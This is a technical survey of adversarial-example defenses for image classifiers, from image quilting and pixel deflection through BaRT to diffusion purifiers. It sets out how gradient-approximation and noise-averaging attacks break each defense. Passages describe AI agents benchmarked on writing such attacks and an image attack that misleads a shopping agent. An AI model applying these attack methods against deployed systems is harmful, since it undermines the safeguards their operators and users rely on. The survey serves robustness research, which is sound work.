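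Image quilting rebuilds the whole input image from patches of clean training images, so the output contains none of the pixels the attacker could have changed. The defense has a database of one million 5 by 5 pixel patches. For each part of the input, it finds the ten most similar patches, picks one at random, and joins neighboring patches along the least visible seam.

Guo and colleagues retrained the classifier on transformed images and ran four attacks on it without telling the attacker about the transformation. They measured distortion as the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, both as vectors. At an average distortion of 0.06, accuracy was:

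| Defense | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | 65.4% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 44.9% | 41.1% |
| Total variation minimization | 66.3% | 31.4% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 48.4% |
| Image quilting | 69.7% | 39.6% | 33.2% | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 80.3% | 69.2% | 5.1% | 1.8% | 22.2% |

Their main claim was that the best defense eliminated 60% of these oblivious attacks and 90% of black-box attacks. The defense looks much better than adversarial training, but the adversarially trained model had trained on single-step FGSM examples, so its collapse under iterated attacks is no surprise. That model was also a different and larger network.

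Athalye and colleagues attacked both new defenses with BPDA inside EOT, using the identity function for the backward pass. This works even for quilting, which replaces all of the attacker's pixels with clean patches, because those pixels still determine which patches the defense picks.

At a distortion of 0.01, the smallest that Guo and colleagues considered, the strongest defenses had kept more than 60% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 0% and made the classifier give every image the label the attacker had chosen. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that quilting might be more robust if the attacker lacked full details of the process.

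### Pixel deflection

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) describes a defense that makes much smaller changes. It replaces a random pixel with another random pixel from a small window around it, and repeats this about 100 times, affecting roughly 0.1% of the image.

The defense mostly leaves the main object unchanged. It computes a heat map of the regions that support the classifier's prediction and is more likely to skip pixels with higher values on the map. An attack may have changed the top prediction, but the correct class is usually still among the five most likely, so the map is a weighted sum over those five classes, with each class counting half as much as the one before.

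A denoising step then cleans up both the misplaced pixels and some of the adversarial noise. It rewrites the image as a set of wavelet coefficients, which describe detail at different scales and positions, and shrinks each coefficient $c$ toward zero by a threshold $T$:

$$c \mapsto \mathrm{sign}(c)\,\max(0, |c| - T).$$

Thresholding sets small coefficients to zero, since they are more likely to be noise. The threshold adapts to the image and is lower where the signal is strong.

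On ImageNet images that the classifier gets right without an attack, a majority vote over ten runs raised accuracy from 5% to 98% under C&W and from 20% to 82% under FGSM, while clean accuracy stayed at 99%. However, all the attacks were oblivious to the defense. Pixel deflection without denoising brought accuracy under FGSM to 80%. Moving one pixel in a thousand can hardly erase a perturbation that covers the whole image, so the recovery probably depended heavily on how fragile the attacked images were.

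Prakash and colleagues left out PGD because they thought it did not scale well to large images. Athalye and Carlini then used PGD, with BPDA for the pixel replacement, and accuracy fell to 0% at ε = 4/255. For 97% of images, a targeted version produced the attacker's chosen label in at least nine out of ten runs. The identity function approximates deflection especially well because deflection leaves 99.9% of the pixels unchanged.

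### A barrage of transformations

A defender can combine many random transformations if one alone is too predictable. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) describes BaRT, which has a pool of 25 transformations, including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise, color changes and blurring. For each image, BaRT picks several and applies them in random order, each with random settings. There are $n!/(n-k)!$ ways to pick and order $k$ transformations out of $n$ (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Picking 5 out of 25 gives 6.4 million sequences, before counting the settings.

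Raff and colleagues knew about the 2018 attacks and tested BaRT against BPDA combined with EOT. According to an NVIDIA post, the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses for 57.1% of attacked images, a top-5 accuracy 24 times the previous best. In November 2022, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* still listed BaRT among the few defenses that had held up against attacks tailored to them.

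By then, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner had shown in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) that the original test of BaRT was too weak. BaRT's designers had trained a small neural network to approximate each transformation and used these networks for BPDA. Each output pixel in these networks depends only on input pixels less than 11 positions away. A crop can move pixels much farther, so the network cannot approximate it. Errors also build up because the attacker has to pass the gradient through several of these networks in a row.

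The original code was not public, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ε = 16/255. The rebuilt defense had 88.1% accuracy on clean images. The three attacks below differ only in how they compute gradients:

| Gradients through the transformations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% |
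| Identity function | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Attacks that used networks trained to imitate BaRT's transformations did worse than attacks that treated the transformations as the identity function. BPDA's success depends on how well its differentiable approximation matches the transformation it replaces, and many of BaRT's transformations didn't need an approximation because they are already differentiable.

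BaRT might have failed because of poor settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues also built the strongest defense of this type they could. It used only differentiable transformations, and an automated search tuned how often and how strongly to apply them. It kept 70.8% accuracy under the usual EOT attack but only 6.3% under a new attack.

The new attack deals with noisy gradients. When each draw applies a different chain of transformations, the gradients disagree, and an average over ten or twenty draws is still unreliable. For a smooth, convex problem, the error of gradient descent after $T$ steps is of order

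$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where σ measures the noise in the gradient. Once the second term dominates, gradients that are three times as noisy require nine times as many steps. A classifier's loss isn't convex, but the attacks followed the same pattern, with less noise giving a stronger attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues made three changes. First, they averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws and maximized the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one, whereas EOT computes a separate loss for each draw. Second, they gave more weight to gradients that pass through the network's skip connections, which are more consistent between draws. Third, they used an optimizer that combines several running averages of past gradients, so each step uses information from many earlier samples. The optimizer had the largest effect, reducing accuracy to 23% on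 its own, while the other two changes without it reduced accuracy only to 51%.

The defense kept 85.5% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks for testing defenses, even with EOT. AutoAttack usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defense is random. A researcher who relied on AutoAttack would have concluded that the defense was nearly unbreakable.

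Adversarial training without any random transformations kept 37.1% accuracy under attack on the same dataset, though its clean accuracy was 78%, compared with 89% for the random defense. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy under attack only from 6.3% to 8.7%. Training used 50 attack steps per image, but the attack needs more than a thousand to reach full strength, and running that many during training would have taken too much computation. On CIFAR-10, the combination reached 41.3%, below the 45% to 47% from adversarial training alone.

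### Whether randomness helps at all

EOT became the standard answer to randomized defenses, and few people checked whether it was necessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, reran earlier attacks with a single random draw per step, which amounts to turning EOT off:

| Defense | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Success |
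|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding (Xie et al.) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Guo et al. | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Randomly switching off neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Xiao et al. | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth et al. | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The last two are later defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. Gao and colleagues attribute the results to running more, smaller steps, but the attack on resizing and padding used fewer steps of the same size as before, and the attack on Guo and colleagues' defense used the same number of steps, each a hundredth of the size. Handling the 12,528 patterns, which had seemed computationally impossible, took a total of 200 gradient computations per image.

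Ordinary PGD works against random transformations because each step uses a new random draw, and the draws average out over hundreds of steps. In a test with random rotations of up to 90 degrees in either direction, 50 steps with one draw each did exactly as well as ten steps with five draws each.

EOT does help when the randomness is strong. Gao and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which adds heavy Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. At a noise level of 0.5 (on the 0 to 1 pixel scale), an attack using 100 steps with ten random draws per step made the classifier output the attacker's chosen label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw per step.

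A defender could add more randomness, as BaRT does, but the classifier must still recognize the transformed images, so designers usually retrain it on them. A classifier that learned to ignore the transformations perfectly would satisfy $F(t(x)) = F(x)$ for every image $x$ and every transformation $t$, and the defense would have no effect.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an "image" that is a single number. The two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and the values in each class follow a normal distribution centered at the class label with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier outputs the sign of the number. An attacker can shift the number by up to ε = 0.5.

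Without a defense, the classifier is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attacker's shift reduces this to Φ(0.5) = 69.1%, so 69.1/84.1 = 82.2% of the originally correct answers remain correct.

The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1. This moves the two classes to +2 and 0 and raises their standard deviation to √2. The classifier still splits at zero, so it gets 92.1% of the first class right but only half of the second, for an average of 71.1%. Under attack the average is

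$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-0.5}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right] = 60.9\%.$$

The surviving share has risen to 85.7%, so the defense seems to work. Retraining moves the split from 0 to 1, halfway between the shifted classes, which recovers some accuracy but loses some of the apparent robustness. A majority vote over many random draws then cancels the noise and returns the classifier to its original behavior.

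| Stage | Right without attack | Right under attack | Share of right answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Retrained classifier | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The middle column is robust accuracy in the usual sense, and the defense never improves it. The surviving share rises only because the noise makes the classifier get many images wrong before any attack, and a disproportionate number of those images were easy to attack. Many evaluations, including several described above, count only images that the classifier gets right without an attack, so a defense can score higher by causing mistakes on unattacked images.

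Their theorem shows that, for the steps in between, the robustness that the defense provides strictly decreases as the classifier becomes less sensitive to the random transformation, either by moving its split or by adding votes. The proof applies only to this simple model, but experiments on Imagenette showed the same pattern. With up to six BaRT transformations, retraining raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%.

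In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, the same researchers wrote that they found no evidence that such defenses work against white-box attackers. They see some value against black-box attackers who can send only a few queries, because the randomness makes the model's outputs noisy and harder to learn from.

### The cost of designing attacks

BaRT went unbroken for three years largely because breaking it took expert effort. Running a finished attack is often easy by comparison, so a defense's apparent security can depend on whether anyone has had time to study it.

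Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They collected 51 implementations of published defenses, not only preprocessing ones, and added 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. For each defense, an agent received the code and 1,000 images and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. The agent succeeded if accuracy fell below half of what it was on clean images.

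Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defenses, according to the paper's headline figure (the paper's counts range from six to nine out of 51). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defenses. Running the language model cost at most a few dollars per defense. These results date from March 2025. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the results are a historical baseline and a poor guide to what current models can do.

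The agents worked in four stages. On the real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full PGD attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old version of the machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that it didn't have. The agents also struggled with obfuscated gradients, and never found a way around the problem when the gradient existed but did not lead to adversarial examples.

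## Learned purifiers: denoisers, generative models and diffusion

A learned purifier is a model meant to turn an attacked image back into a natural one. Designers hoped it would succeed where compression and random resizing had failed, because it learns from clean images what images normally look like.

### The first learned purifiers

MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They are trained only on clean images, so they should reconstruct unusual images poorly. MagNet rejects an image if the reconstruction error is large, and otherwise passes the reconstruction to the classifier. Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet without access to its autoencoders. They trained their own and made adversarial images that fooled both those and MagNet.

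The high-level representation guided denoiser won the 2017 competition in which random resizing came second. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it. An ordinary denoiser leaves faint noise that grows as it passes through the classifier's layers, so this one is trained to restore the classifier's internal response to the clean image instead of the pixel values. But because the denoiser is differentiable, Athalye and Carlini could run unmodified PGD through it and the classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 4/255.

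PixelDefend uses a generative model that estimates how likely each pixel value is, given the pixels before it. Adversarial images tend to score as unlikely, so PixelDefend moves each pixel, within a limit, to a more likely value. Its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% for perturbations of about 8/255, but the BPDA attack reduced it to 9%.

Defense-GAN replaces the input image $x$ with a similar image from a generator $G$, which turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. It searches for the $z$ that minimizes $\lVert G(z) - x \rVert^2$ and passes $G(z)$ to the classifier. On MNIST, its accuracy was 55% under BPDA. Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would return unchanged. The remaining accuracy therefore depended on the search being imperfect, and a better generator would not have solved the problem.

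### How DiffPure works

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which became the standard defense of this type. It uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images at many noise levels. DiffPure adds some noise to the attacked image and starts the model from there, rather than from pure noise as image generators do.

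The first step mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $z$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,z.$$

The time $t^*$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and $\alpha$ falls from 1 toward 0 along the way. The second step goes back from $t^*$ to 0 in many small steps of length $\Delta t$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[x + 2 s_\theta(x,t)\big]\Delta t + \sqrt{\beta(t)\Delta t}\;z'.$$

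Here $\beta(t)$ sets how fast noise is added or removed, and $s_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction in which the image becomes more likely. Each step also adds a little fresh noise $z'$, so purifying the same image twice gives different results.

With the usual noise schedule and $t^* = 0.1$, the added noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels out of 255, relative to the image. The attacker can change each pixel by at most 8 levels. The denoiser can hardly distinguish this perturbation from the added noise and should remove both, while the outline of a truck or a horse is still visible in the noisy image.

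More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys content. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily harder to tell apart as $t^*$ grows. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) point out in *NADD* that this doesn't guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. In their example of a panda eating bamboo, the bamboo degrades first, and at higher noise the panda is no longer recognizable.

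A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it is lowest with no purification. It explains why $t^*$ should be small, but not why purification should help.

### The cost of gradients

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than adversarial training achieved at the time. Most of the later dispute concerns how they computed the gradients.

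A PGD attack on the whole system has to backpropagate through every denoising step. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every network evaluation, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which obtains the gradient by solving a second differential equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. This needs little memory, but the solver introduces numerical errors into the gradient.

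Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. These gradients are also approximate, but they made the attack much stronger. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients from the shortened process.

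Attackers can also compute exact gradients. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, used checkpointing, which saves only the image after each denoising step and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. In their test on a related purifier, checkpointing doubled the running time, whereas ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps. Their attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 42.75%, though a full attack can take several days.

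Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found problems in all the earlier implementations they examined. In some, rounding could make the denoiser run at slightly different noise levels in the backward pass than in the forward pass. Others averaged over too few random draws.

Two earlier attacks had tried to compensate with better strategies. DiffAttack adds a loss at every denoising step to push the image away from its normal denoising path, and DiffHammer concentrates on the purification runs that seem most vulnerable. When Kassis and colleagues reran both against DiffPure with corrected gradients and scored by majority vote, DiffAttack did no better than the ordinary attack, and DiffHammer beat it by about one percentage point, or three images.

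BPDA avoids all this computation, but it barely works here. It left DiffPure at 81% in Lee and Kim's test and at 80% to 86% in Du and colleagues'. The identity function, which BPDA substitutes for the purifier when computing gradients, approximates the purifier's output reasonably well but poorly approximates how that output responds to small changes. If the attacker brightens a pixel by 8 levels, the denoiser will probably remove most of the change, while BPDA assumes that all of it gets through. BPDA therefore tends to find perturbations that would fool the classifier alone, and the purifier is good at removing those.

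### How to score a random defense

An attacked image may fool the classifier after one purification and fail after the next, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a success. Suppose every attacked image is misclassified in 20% of purifications:

- If the test purifies each image once, robust accuracy is 80%.
- If it purifies each image ten times and an attack needs at least six wrong answers to succeed, robust accuracy is 99%.
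- If a single wrong answer in ten counts as a success for the attacker, robust accuracy is 11%.

These rules suit different situations. A single purification matches how DiffPure was meant to run, but the result is noisy. Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images three times and got 48%, 57% and 58%. A majority vote suits a defender who is willing to run ten purifications per image. The worst-case rule, which DiffHammer introduced, suits an attacker who can resubmit an image until it gets through, as a spammer can.

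The main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 are:

| Study | Gradients | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process | One purification | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average over 50 | 42.75% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Any failure in ten | 17.19% |

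The studies also used different attacks, images and classifiers. Kassis and colleagues tested 256 images on a larger network than the other studies used. With so few images, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so 39.45% and 42.75% are consistent with each other.

The 17.19% figure comes from a strict test. Kassis and colleagues checked ten purifications at every step of an attack that could run for 100 steps, so the attacker had up to 1,000 chances per image to cause a single misclassification. Under this rule, even BPDA, which is otherwise nearly useless, reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 32.81%, compared with 72.27% under majority vote. Du and colleagues warn that stopping at the first failure can overstate an attack's success. For a defender who purifies several times, about 40% is the better estimate.

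Adversarial training does much better at the same budget. The best adversarially trained classifier compared in *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) keeps 72.46%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reached about 74% with a larger network. These classifiers are deterministic, so the choice of scoring rule does not affect their results.

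### Smooth perturbations

PGD often changes neighboring pixels by very different amounts, and DiffPure's noise can easily hide such changes. Kassis and colleagues therefore adapted a method for removing watermarks from images. Their attack passes the image through a chain of blurring filters whose settings vary from pixel to pixel, and optimizes those settings together with direct changes to the pixels. The resulting perturbation varies smoothly across the image and survives the noise, much as a coarse perturbation survives JPEG.

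On CIFAR-10, this left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. On ImageNet it left 0%.

The attack limits LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how a neural network responds to the original and altered images, to 0.05 and sets no ε. Individual pixels may change by more than 8/255, so the 3.13% cannot be compared directly with the figures in the table. It is still a poor result for a defense meant to stop imperceptible attacks in general. Adversarial training against small pixel changes did not help either, as the attack reduced a classifier trained this way to 0.78%.

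### Defenses published in 2026

NADD, the defense by Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure. To preserve the content, it pulls the image toward a random point a small distance from the input as it denoises. The pull has to stop before denoising ends, because when Nguyen and colleagues left it on throughout, the model rebuilt the perturbation and accuracy under attack fell close to zero.

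NADD uses at most 38 denoising steps, few enough to compute full gradients through all of them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT was 59.52%, well above DiffPure but below the 65% to 66% of adversarially trained classifiers of the same size. Its main result is a record 44.23% on ImageNet at 4/255, measured with AutoAttack. This is weaker evidence of robustness because NADD's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack, almost 12 points higher than under PGD.

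TARO, proposed by Wesego and Rooshenas, denoises the image at two or three noise levels, combines the results into a target, and moves the image toward that target over several rounds. The high-noise result supplies the overall structure and the low-noise result supplies detail. They reported up to 88.57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, far above adversarial training.

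However, that attack used a one-step approximation of the gradient. When Wesego and Rooshenas computed the gradient through the full process, using AutoAttack with EOT on 128 images, the accuracy of the two-level version of TARO fell from 88.27% to 71.09%. A variant with a second network trained on adversarial perturbations had 87.50% accuracy, about the same as under the approximate attack.

This result is surprising, and the evidence for it is weak. Lee and Kim had already found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, which kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD with EOT. An attack with PGD, EOT and full gradients would be a better test. The same variant also kept 90.10% accuracy under DiffBreak's smooth perturbations, but on only 64 images, and Wesego and Rooshenas do not state how that attack obtained its gradients.

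Their own paper shows how much this can matter. CLIPure, another defense that adjusts the image in rounds, had reported 91.1% accuracy. Each round changes the image $z_t$ by a gradient step,

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \nabla L(z_t), \qquad \frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial z_t} = I - \eta \nabla^2 L(z_t).$$

By default, PyTorch treats the inner gradient $\nabla L(z_t)$ as a constant, so the second derivative disappears and only the identity $I$ remains. The evaluation then effectively, and unintentionally, becomes BPDA with the identity function. When Wesego and Rooshenas restored the second-derivative term, CLIPure's accuracy fell to 0%.

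*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers on a more realistic task, in which an AI agent has to choose the requested product from five on a web page. The attacker controls the photo of a wrong product and can change its pixels by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable. Without a defense, the attack succeeded on 43 of 60 pages.

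| Defense | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Attacker unaware of defense | Attacker aware of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| DC-4 (diffusion) | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The attacks on the diffusion purifiers used exact gradients with checkpointing, and only JPEG needed BPDA. The comparison therefore seems fair, and diffusion clearly beat JPEG. But the diffusion figures are upper bounds, measured on 60 pages using 60 attack steps with two random draws each. When Lin and colleagues ran a longer attack on 20 pages, DC-4 lost only 2.5 more points, but a simpler diffusion purifier lost 15. They did not report results of the longer attack for the version with more noise.

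Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that a defender who keeps the choice of purifier secret to stay in the middle column gains little protection. They made adversarial images using one fast diffusion purifier and tried them on systems with other purifiers, including filters, JPEG and several diffusion methods. At 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker did need to know the classifier, which was the same behind every purifier.

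### Denoising with a guarantee

A stronger attack could lower any of these figures, but randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies that Gao and colleagues tested, gives a guarantee that no attack can break. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label comes up with probability at least $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with a straight-line (ℓ2) length below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the majority vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser in front of the classifier, and later researchers used diffusion models for this. The guarantee covers the denoiser and classifier as a single function, so it holds even if the denoiser can be fooled. This requires thousands of noisy copies per image, and the estimate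 of $p$ still has a small chance of being wrong. The guaranteed radius is also small: with σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99 it is 0.58, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. A larger σ can extend the radius, but it also destroys more of the image, as a larger $t^*$ does in DiffPure.
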